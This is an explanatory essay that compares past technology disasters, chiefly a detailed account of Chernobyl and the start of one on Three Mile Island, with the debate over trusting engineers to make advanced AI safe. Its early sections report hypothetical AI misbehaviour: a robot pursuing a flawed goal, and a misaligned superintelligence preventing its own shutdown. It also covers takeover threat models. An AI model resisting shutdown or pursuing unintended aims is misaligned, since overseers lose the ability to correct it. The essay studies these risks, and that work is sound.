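# Industrial safety failures and the "trust the engineers" argument: what past technology disasters suggest about advanced AI

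## Why engineers are trusted to make technology safe, and how that trust is tested

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, plants and vehicles from harming people. During the twentieth century, its methods and public regulation made factories, homes and transport far less deadly. Both sides of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite that record. Some prominent scientists hold that advanced AI will become safe much as airliners did, because engineers test what they build and correct its faults. The best known are Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, disagrees. Engineers have also declared systems safe that later failed disastrously, and the usual counterexample is the Chernobyl reactor.

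The dispute is about the gap between intended and actual safety. Intended safety is the level that designers, operators or regulators believe or declare a system to have. Actual safety is the level that accidents, near misses and later investigations reveal. The gap can stay hidden for years, because a dangerous system that has not yet failed looks much like a safe one.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

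Suppose a pipeline fills a tank with petrol at a fuel depot. An operator watches the level on a screen and closes a valve when the petrol reaches a mark. If the operator misses the mark, an automatic switch closes the valve. Petrol above the mark is a hazard, which is a state that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. One night the operator looks away and the switch sticks, but a passing colleague notices the rising level in time. A year later the switch sticks again, nobody passes, and the tank overflows and burns. The first incident was a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event with the same cause as the later accident.

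The depot has both an operator and a switch because its designers expect each to fail occasionally. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. They estimate the chance of an accident using probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the estimated chances of the failures that could lead to it. If each of the two safeguards fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, multiplying the two probabilities gives a joint failure once in a million times.

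That multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. In general, the chance of both failing is the chance that the operator fails times the chance that the switch fails *given that the operator has failed*. Suppose the screen and the switch both take their reading from the same float in the tank, and the float jams once in 10,000 fillings. Each safeguard, examined alone, can still fail only once in 1,000 demands, but the two now fail together at least once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the multiplication gives. In the worst case, where one failure always brings the other, they fail together once in 1,000 and the second safeguard adds no protection.

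Testing the operator and the switch separately would not reveal the shared float. Measuring the rate of double failures directly is also impractical, because the depot would need about three million fillings without one before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. At one filling a day, that would take more than 8,000 years. Estimates of very small accident probabilities therefore almost always rest on an argument about whether safeguards fail independently, and they are only as reliable as that argument.

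### How developers make frontier AI systems

Aircraft engineers design an airliner part by part, and they can say what each part is for. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, choose the layout of a large network of simple computing units and a procedure for training it, and the procedure sets the network's billions of internal numbers. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the main steps for language models. The model first learns from a mass of text to predict which words are likely to follow a given sequence. Experts then supply good answers for further training. People also rate the model's outputs, and the procedure adjusts the numbers so that outputs like the well-rated ones become more likely. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can do the checking. Engineers never write down the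 rule by which the system will answer a particular question, so an inspector cannot look it up. One consequence, according to LeCun, is that developers can train for common questions, but there are always many rarer ones that the training did not cover, and on these a system that had seemed clever can suddenly produce nonsense.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell gave the example of a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. The robot is working properly, but its aim omits something its owners care about. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Russell said one might arise if machines became good enough at AI research to redesign themselves repeatedly. The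 worry about advanced AI is that a superintelligence could be misaligned. The robot's owners can switch it off, but a misaligned superintelligence might foresee the attempt and prevent it.

### The case for trusting the engineers

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He argues that as societies came to value human life more highly, governments and engineers used accident figures to write regulations, add protective devices and change designs. He sees no reason why AI should be an exception, since developers build it in increments, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it afterwards.

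Pinker adds that the familiar disaster stories are self-refuting. In one, an AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He argues that this could happen only if people were gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and if the machine were brilliant at everything except understanding what they meant. He considers weighing conflicting goals part of intelligence itself, not something an engineer could forget to install. In his email in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he argues that nobody builds a complex technology to pursue one goal regardless of all else, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

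LeCun has made a similar case for a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking post in which LeCun likened a robot takeover to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no off switch. His point was that a takeover would require many stupid mistakes at once. He later compared AI to aircraft. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he asked readers to imagine someone in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand passengers without a test flight. Nobody would do that, and airliners became very safe over decades of careful refinement. He said that anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes rare expertise. This is a serious point, because an outsider's ability to imagine a failure is weak evidence about whether specialists can prevent it.

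LeCun told TIME that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem for superintelligent AI, because they had no good design for such a system. He proposes hard-wiring certain objectives so that the system cannot produce an output that violates them. For a long time he also thought the problem was remote. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today with worry about turbojet safety in 1920. His more recent forecasts are shorter. According to Digital Watch's conference summary, *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks human-level AI is possible within five to ten years, probably from designs other than today's language models, and expects careful engineering and regulation to make it as safe as air travel. In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, he had no doubt that machines would eventually match people in every domain. If the five-to-ten-year forecast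 is right, engineers will have only years for the kind of gradual refinement that took decades in aviation.

Russell himself told Quanta Magazine that makers have a huge economic incentive to get their robots' values right, since people would stop buying robots after one or two put a cat in the oven. Ordinary engineering work on AI safety is also under way. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in Tech Policy Press, describes a survey of published research which found that roughly two-thirds of papers propose or test concrete ways to reduce a risk, and that very few deal with human extinction. A count of papers cannot show what companies install in their products, but it suggests that AI safety is developing as other engineering disciplines have.

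### Russell's reply

Russell answered both men by name in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that advanced societies with a culture of safety had still produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. But his main complaint was that Pinker had misunderstood this culture, which, when it works, consists of people pointing out how a system could fail and finding ways to prevent it. Russell argued that citing the culture of safety as a reason not to raise the alarm removes what makes it work.

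The two debated the following year in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), and their positions moved closer. Pinker agreed that engineers should try to anticipate failures, and conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. He still did not accept that flooded towns and forced cancer experiments were among the failures worth anticipating. They agreed that nuclear power had been held back, but disagreed about why. Pinker blamed exaggerated fear of a technology that kills far fewer people than fossil fuels do, and attributed Chernobyl to Soviet bungling. Russell blamed the industry's neglect of the risk, and added that the Japanese nuclear industry had also failed, though nobody could call it unsophisticated or careless about safety.

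Russell's more fundamental objection is technical. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Giving it several goals instead of one, as Pinker suggests, does not help, because they still combine into a single ranking of possible futures. The machine can push anything the designers leave out of that ranking to an extreme if doing so improves its score on the rest. Russell remarked that nobody would think to list the colour of the sky among human values, though plenty of people would mind if it changed. He also doubted that testing could catch such omissions. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuits. A test of a superintelligent system would have to cover all the ways the system could use the world.

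Russell's diagnosis has since shifted. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that language models do not fit the standard model well, because they learn to imitate people and may pick up human goals and pursue them as their own. A defender of LeCun could fairly reply that the danger depends on the design, and that designs change. But it is also awkward for those who trust engineers to make AI safe if the field's leading textbook author has had to revise, within five years, his view of what the main failure would be.

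### Bridges that don't fall down

Both camps cite the same remark in support of their position. In the 2020 debate, Pinker quoted Russell as saying that no one talks about "building bridges that don't fall down"; people just call it building bridges. Pinker took this as a description of engineering in general. In his view, AI that avoids idiotic mistakes is simply AI, and needs no special movement to make it safe.

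Russell draws the opposite conclusion from the same thought. He thinks the bridge builders set a standard that AI developers do not yet meet. In the 2024 talk he objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that a finished system arrives like an alien spaceship and a separate group then tries to make it safe. He wants developers to build safe AI from the start, out of parts they understand, so that people can analyse the whole system as they would a power station or an aeroplane.

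The history of bridges supports Russell on this narrow point. According to a slide from a 2002 conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed. The slide is weak evidence for the exact fraction, but it also lists what civil engineers have adopted since: the study of failures, redundancy, and structures three to six times as strong as the calculated load requires. Safety became inseparable from bridge building after many bridges had fallen. TIME's editors made a similar point in a note on LeCun's turbojet comparison, saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety. People can learn this way only if each failure is small enough to survive. Russell said in 2020 that he did not think destruction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible, partly because he expected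 early warnings. He later sounded less sure; in TIME's *Stuart Russell* he thought it more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

### Three claims in one phrase

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims under the phrase "trust the engineers":

1. Engineers know what is dangerous about the system.
2. Their organisations act on what the engineers know.
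3. Someone outside the organisation can check.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. When Pinker calls the scenarios self-refuting and LeCun attributes them to stupid mistakes, they are mostly claiming that a competent engineer would know enough to see the danger. Russell denies this in his points about unlisted values and untestable systems. But an engineer may see a danger and still be overruled by a manager with a deadline, and more research will not prevent that. Russell touched on this problem in the debate when he described a Communist Party committee at Chernobyl that kept insisting nothing bad was happening.

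Russell also recounted a Facebook exchange with LeCun, who worked for the company at the time. LeCun had said that only extreme stupidity could lead anyone to give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what users see by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. Russell is the only source for this story. It supports both men's arguments, because the company's engineers found and corrected the error through the iterative refinement LeCun describes, but they did so after the system had reached a vast public.

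Outside checking requires an inspector with access to the system, the skill to judge it and the power to stop it. In his history of falling death rates, Pinker gives regulators a large share of the credit, so his argument depends on this claim as much as on the other two. AI developers are in a harder position than aircraft makers on outside checking. Russell said in 2024 that the companies resist any rule requiring a high-confidence statement about safety because they cannot make one for systems trained with current methods.

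Nine cases follow, from a reactor explosion in 1986 to an AI accident in July 2026. For each, we ask who knew of the hazard beforehand, what the organisation did with that knowledge, and whether anyone outside could have found out. After the cases, we consider whether reactors and aircraft resemble AI closely enough for us to learn about AI from them.

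## Chernobyl, 1986: an emergency stop that raised the reactor's power

The fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at about 1:24 a.m. on 26 April 1986, while staff were testing a safety feature. Seconds earlier, an operator had pressed the emergency button, which sends control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Because of the reactor's condition that night, the rods first made the reaction stronger.

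The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG wrote the report, known as INSAG-7, to correct its own 1986 account, INSAG-1. INSAG-7 includes the findings of a Soviet state commission, chaired by the engineer N. A. Shteynberg, which re-examined the accident in 1990 and 1991.

### How the reactor worked

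A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases two or three neutrons, and if on average exactly one of them splits another atom, the reaction runs at a steady rate. The neutrons come out too fast to split uranium efficiently, so the core contains a moderator to slow them down. A coolant carries away the heat. Most power reactors use ordinary water for both purposes. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a type the Soviet Union built only on its own territory, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the coolant is water, which boils as it flows up through the pressure tubes that hold the fuel.

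Water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils away in a reactor that has no other moderator, the neutrons stay too fast and the reaction weakens. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing the neutrons, and steam absorbs fewer of them than water does. More steam can therefore strengthen the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say a reactor with this property has a positive void coefficient.

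Suppose each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. Reactivity, defined as (*k* − 1)/*k*, is zero when the reaction is steady and positive when it is growing. A generation lasts about a thousandth of a second, so if every neutron appeared at once, a *k* of 1.01 would multiply the power by about 20,000 in one second. Reactors are controllable because a small fraction of the neutrons, about half a per cent, appear seconds later. Physicists call this fraction β. While reactivity stays below β, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so people and machinery have time to respond. Above β, it can grow without them. The IAEA reported that an RBMK in its usual fuelling state would gain four to five times β in reactivity if all its cooling water turned to steam.

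At normal power, other effects outweighed this one and a rise in power tended to correct itself, but those effects no longer outweighed it at the low power used in the test.

Low power also caused a buildup of xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. In steady running, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, the iodine already in the core keeps turning into xenon, but fewer neutrons remain to destroy it. The extra xenon suppresses the reaction, so operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor going.

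Control rods are long absorbers that move up and down in channels through the core. Chernobyl's fourth unit had 211. The operators tracked their reserve, called the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the absorption still inside the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. The plant's rules required them to shut the reactor down if the reserve fell to 15. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

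The staff thought of the reserve as a way to keep power even across the core. The core was 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, so large that distant parts behaved almost like separate reactors, and operators needed some rods inserted to balance them. But the reserve also affected the size of the void coefficient and whether an emergency stop would work. The rods took 18 seconds to travel the full height of the core. Partly inserted rods began to absorb more neutrons as soon as they moved further in, while rods drawn up to the top had to travel some distance before they absorbed many.

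The rods could also strengthen the reaction on their way into the core. Nearly every rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part to keep water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core became stronger before the absorber arrived from above. The industry calls an emergency shutdown a scram, and this fault a positive scram.

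The emergency system's effect depended on the reserve of control rods. The Shteynberg commission cited research done after the accident, which found that the system strongly weakened the reaction with a reserve of about 30 rods. With 15, it reduced reactivity by less than β in the first six seconds, and with 7, it strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds.

### The night of the test

If the station lost its electricity supply, the pumps that cooled the core would stop until backup power arrived. The engineers were testing whether they could shorten that gap by drawing current from the turbine as it spun down, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The commission thought this test should have been part of the checks before the unit entered service in December 1983. The plant tried it on Unit 3 in 1982, but the current did not last long enough, and ran further tests in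 1984 and 1985.

The operators began to reduce power at 1:06 a.m. on 25 April, from a full output of 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat. By 3:47 a.m. it was 1,600 MW. At 7:10 a.m. the computer showed a reserve of 13.2 rods, below the limit, but the operators carried on. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test programme required. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at about half power until late evening with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

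The operators resumed reducing the power at 11:10 p.m. The test programme called for at least 700 MW, and at 12:05 a.m. the reactor was at 720. At 12:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power collapsed to about 30 MW. Investigators have never settled why. Xenon was accumulating, and the operators pulled out more rods to bring the power back. By about 1 a.m. they had it steady at 200 MW and could get no higher, but they decided to run the test anyway.

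At such low power, the detectors inside the core were useless. Those outside it were all at mid-height, so the operators could not tell that the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving differently. Between 1:03 and 1:07 they started the last two of the eight main pumps. The water now entered the core only about three degrees below boiling point, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam near the bottom.

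After the accident, specialists at another plant calculated the reserve from a recording of the reactor's state at 1:22:30. They got 8 rods, a figure nobody in the control room had at the time.

The test began at 1:23:04, when the operators shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps drew their power from the turbine and began to slow, and over the next 35 seconds the water flow fell by 10 to 15 per cent. The commission found no sign that the reactor's power rose in that time, or that any instrument reading required action. At 1:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency button. The commission could not establish why, but he may have pressed it only to end the test.

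Three seconds later, the alarms for excessive power and for power rising too fast went off together. Calculations suggest that total power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds, most of it in the lowest two metres of the core. Fuel there overheated, broke up and burst the tubes around it. The vessel enclosing the core could vent steam from only two broken tubes at once, but more broke, and the steam lifted the vessel's 2,000-tonne lid. The rising lid tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down. Cooling water throughout the core flashed to steam, and the reactor gained the full void effect. The control engineer's log for 1:24 records severe shocks.

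This reconstruction is probable but not certain. Small changes in the assumed starting conditions greatly alter the calculated surge. For example, varying the initial distribution of power by 20 per cent gives critical damage in 5 to 40 fuel assemblies. One Soviet design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have destroyed the fuel, and looked for an additional cause. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test and later went to prison for it, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised IAEA report was wrong about the temperature of the water entering the core. The IAEA concluded that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". It added that it hardly mattered whether they were the final cause of the destruction, since they could have been, and the designers had known of the fault.

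### How many people died

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, two workers died that night and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within a few weeks. The association represents the nuclear industry, but it relies here on the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. The committee also attributes about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal, and found no evidence of any other major effect of radiation on public health.

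Much larger official figures are projections of eventual deaths. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, which brought together United Nations agencies and the governments of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation among the 600,000 most exposed people. These deaths can't be counted directly, because about a quarter of any such population, or 150,000 people, would die of cancer anyway, and an increase of less than three per cent spread over decades is too small to detect. The forecasters instead estimated each group's dose and multiplied it by a risk per unit of dose, taken mostly from people who had received much higher doses. It is uncertain whether very small doses carry a proportionally small risk. Projections that apply this method to the whole of Europe are even higher, because they multiply tiny risks by hundreds of millions of people.

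### What the designers knew

Starting in 1973, thirteen years before the accident, engineers at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, measured how losing the cooling water affected reactivity. As the fuel aged and they removed the extra absorbers that came with a fresh load, the effect went from slightly negative to about five times β. This happened because the designers had chosen a core that could burn its fuel for a long time, which was economical. Yet the designers had calculated that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. The commission found that none of the designers, plant operators or regulators explained why the measurements contradicted the calculations.

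On 30 November 1975, an accident at Leningrad's first reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. The ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a commission in 1976, and its recommendations make sense only if its members blamed the design. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster emergency system. Chernobyl still did not have one ten years later, and its operators did not know what had really happened at Leningrad. The Leningrad accident was a precursor to Chernobyl, or close to one, because the operators there had also been running with a reserve well below 15 rods.

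Engineers discovered the positive scram in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also measured it at Chernobyl's fourth unit, the one that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations. The chief designer wrote to all the RBMK plants that operators would be limited to withdrawing no more than 150 rods completely. He never imposed the limit, and the IAEA concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many of those involved seem to have believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

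Even the limit might not have been enough. The commission estimated that it would still have allowed a reserve of only three to five rods, fewer than on the night of the accident. The designers knew that the fault existed but had not worked out how bad it could be. They had no calculations or measurements of the void effect below half power, and the accident began at about six per cent. The three-dimensional computer models needed for such work had become available only shortly before. So the first claim behind "trust the engineers", that they know what is dangerous about the system, was only partly true at Chernobyl.

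The operators did not have even this partial knowledge. Their operating rules did not mention that a low reserve could disable the emergency stop. There was no alarm for a low reserve, and no rule against running at low power. The commission also described how a similar accident could have happened without anyone breaking a rule. In certain faults, an automatic system was designed to cut a reactor from full power to 200 or 300 MW. Xenon could then have brought the reserve below 15 within about an hour, and any attempt to shut down after that might have caused a similar accident.

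Outside checking hardly existed. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors. The design broke several Soviet safety regulations, including one that required designers to prove the reactor safe if its power coefficient could become positive. The designers also had to list every departure from the regulations and get each one approved, but they listed none, so nobody had to compensate for the violations.

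### The 1986 account and its correction

Soviet experts presented their explanation of the accident at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They also agreed to the text of the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which attributed the disaster to an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisory group found this explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen repeated the emphasis on human error while assuring the public that their own reactors were different.

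Six years later the group withdrew or changed many of the particular charges.

| Matter | 1986 account | 1992 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| The fall to 30 MW | An operator's error | Cause unknown; probably no error as such |
| Blocking the shutdown triggered by stopping both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | The rules required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
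| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had approved it; it did not affect the accident |
| Running with too few rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, and far more dangerous than the 1986 account recognised |
| The fault in the rods | The Soviet experts did not disclose it | Probably decisive |

Some Soviet experts quickly reached the better explanation. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director that the control rods and the void coefficient were to blame, not the staff. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. A group of experts at the power ministry reached a similar view by the end of the month. In June, a council chaired by the institute's director heard calculations pointing to the design but settled on operator error. Some analysts outside the Soviet Union could not reproduce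 the published power surge from the data released in Vienna, so they searched for a missing mechanism and proposed the positive scram. Soviet experts admitted to it in 1987.

In its revision, the IAEA still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". It was most critical of the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for, and it also thought the operators had treated the disabling of safety systems too lightly. But psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them no better and no worse than those at other Soviet plants, so a more typical crew seems unlikely to have avoided the accident.

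INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report for the habits and priorities that make an organisation put safety first. In 1992 it found this culture lacking among Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant. That finding is fair but a little vague. The documents support the more specific conclusion that the people who knew about the rods did not decide how to run the reactor and had no duty to tell those who did. In his 2020 debate with Russell, Pinker called the accident "Soviet bungling", which is accurate if it includes the design institutes.

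### A standard that AI developers do not meet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argued in a January 2025 thread on X that AI developers fall below Chernobyl's standard of safety. One of his points was that the plant at least had a written limit on its control rods, even though the operators ignored it.

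The operators did break the limit. On the morning of 25 April they ran the reactor for about six hours with a calculated reserve under 15 rods. The commission assumed that they did so knowingly, although the calculation was unreliable at the time because it left out 12 of the rods. It is less fair to say that they ignored the limit that night. The IAEA thought it likely that the operator did not know the reserve during the critical part of the test. He probably knew it was falling, but he had learned from the rulebook that it mattered for balancing the power. The rules were also inconsistent. The chapter on planned shutdowns did not mention the reserve, and a design document put the absolute minimum at 10 rods.

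Correcting this detail changes the comparison with AI more than it weakens it. The limit did not rest on an adequate safety analysis, and the operators who had to obey it did not know its purpose, so a promise from AI companies to be more disciplined would not address the whole problem. Writing limits for AI systems will not help much if developers cannot say which quantity to limit or why a particular value is safe. The RBMK's designers had a well-tested theory of neutrons and twelve years of measurements, and they still set the limit wrong. After the accident, the Soviet authorities doubled the minimum to 30 rods. AI developers have no comparable theory for determining when a model becomes dangerous.

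Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the reactor in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to explain why some engineering problems are unusually hard. The process runs faster than people can react, it feeds on itself, and the margin between working and exploding is narrow. This is right for reactors, and the figures for β show how narrow the margin is. Engineers can manage a core with a *k* of 1.001, but not 1.01. Yudkowsky and Soares expect self-improving AI to be similar, with the further difficulty that a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

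The analogy is weaker here. Physicists know what a reactor core contains and can measure how fast neutrons multiply in it. How fast AI could improve AI depends on computing power, experiments and the difficulty of the remaining problems, and nobody has measured a threshold that corresponds to β. The growth might be explosive or run into limits, and Chernobyl is not evidence for either. Holding AI developers to a reactor's standard also assumes that their products are as hazardous as a reactor. Someone who agrees with LeCun that human-level AI will need a different design can argue that today's systems do not yet call for that standard.

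That reply depends on someone noticing when the systems do begin to call for it. The RBMK's designers had good data on the reactor at high power and a long record of running it there. But the void effect grew as the fuel aged, and became overwhelming in a state that the operators reached through a delayed test and a fault in the controls. The designers could learn little about that state from safe operation at high power. Developers would face a similar problem if they tested an AI system thoroughly as a chatbot and then connected it to power stations or laboratories, even if the system never improved itself.

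### Forecasts of an "AI Chernobyl"

In 2026 the name "Chernobyl" was also used for a possible future accident shocking enough to make governments regulate AI. Russell spoke of the possibility at an AI summit in India in February, where NDTV quoted him as saying that the chief executives building the technology themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. In Noema's interview *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he described a conversation with one of these executives, whom he did not name. The executive thought governments would either step in after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or never step in at all, and he considered the first outcome the best case. Russell says competitive pressure keeps the companies from stopping on their own. A company that stopped alone until it had solved the problem of control would lose its investors, so its chief executive waits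 for someone to stop all of them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expected an AI "Chernobyl" either by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026), which summarises his November interview with the Guardian. He had in mind a cyberattack using AI that cut off electricity, or one that shut down the financial system for a week, and thought it might at last make people pay attention. He gave a similar warning to Channel 4 News later that month. Its report, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), said he described developers as creating "alien beings" that could threaten humanity.

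Executives also worry that such an event would turn the public against their products, according to reporting by The Economist that Tangermann relays in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. He also quotes Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, who compared the risk to the Hindenburg disaster, after which the world lost interest in airships. Russell's executive hopes an accident would lead to rules under which the industry can carry on safely, whereas Wooldridge describes the end of an industry. Nuclear power's own accidents led to some new safety rules and some decline in the industry.

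These warnings predict both that the accident will happen and how governments will respond. The first prediction rests on expert judgement about what AI systems can now do to computer networks, and Hinton's dates are no more precise than that judgement. The history of the RBMK is useful but mixed evidence about the second. Within six weeks of the explosion, the Soviet authorities had announced extra absorbers, a higher minimum reserve and new limits on how far operators could raise the rods. Engineers had proposed several of these remedies years earlier, but the authorities acted on them only after the disaster.

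But the 1975 accident at Leningrad also released radioactivity, and it changed almost nothing. It was smaller than Chernobyl, and the ministry that had designed the reactor controlled the explanation. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, was public and much studied, but the IAEA's director general wrote in 1992 that the Soviet Union had not acted on its lessons either. Even after Chernobyl, the first official explanation concealed the fault in the rods from the rest of the world. If an AI system caused a blackout or shut down banks for a week, the disruption would be impossible to hide, but the cause might be easier to hide if the company that built the system had the only detailed records of what it had done.

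## Three Mile Island, 1979: small faults that combined

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its cooling water and about half its core melted. It had been in commercial service for less than three months. The containment building held, and people nearby received very little radiation. None of the faults that morning was serious by itself. President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to find out how they had combined to cause the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power.

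### The accident

The reactor heated water under high pressure, which kept it liquid. In the steam generators, this water passed its heat to a separate supply, the feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with a cushion of steam above it, controlled the pressure in the reactor's circuit.

Just after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled the valves of a purification unit. The same leak had occurred at least twice before, and the company had not fixed it. With no feedwater to carry heat away, the pressure in the reactor's circuit rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction. But radioactive material in the fuel still gave off about 6 per cent as much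 heat as before, enough to destroy the core if nothing removed it.

Three emergency feedwater pumps started at once, but a closed valve blocked each of the two lines to the steam generators. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the emergency pumps, and had probably never reopened them. Two lamps in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one lamp, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes. The commission concluded that this delay hardly affected the outcome, except by distracting the operators from a worse problem.

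The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. The valve's lamp showed only whether electricity was holding it open. When the lamp went out, the operators assumed the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 120 cubic metres of water escaped, more than a third of the water in the reactor's cooling circuit.

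Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure would be hard to control. A few minutes later, they shut down one emergency pump and cut the other to less than a tenth of the original flow. But the pressurizer was filling because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water into it. The operators then drained off more water.

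The operators had several clues that the valve was open. Under the procedures, a temperature above 200°F (93°C) in the valve's drain pipe meant that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But the valves had leaked slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor was used to readings near 200°F. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator told the commission he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. At 6:22 a.m. someone, possibly a supervisor who had just come on shift, finally had a backup valve closed. By then much of the core was out of the water, and nobody turned the emergency injection back up for almost another hour.

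### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same fault and the same mistake had occurred eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut the emergency injection when they saw the pressurizer filling. They were luckier than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes.

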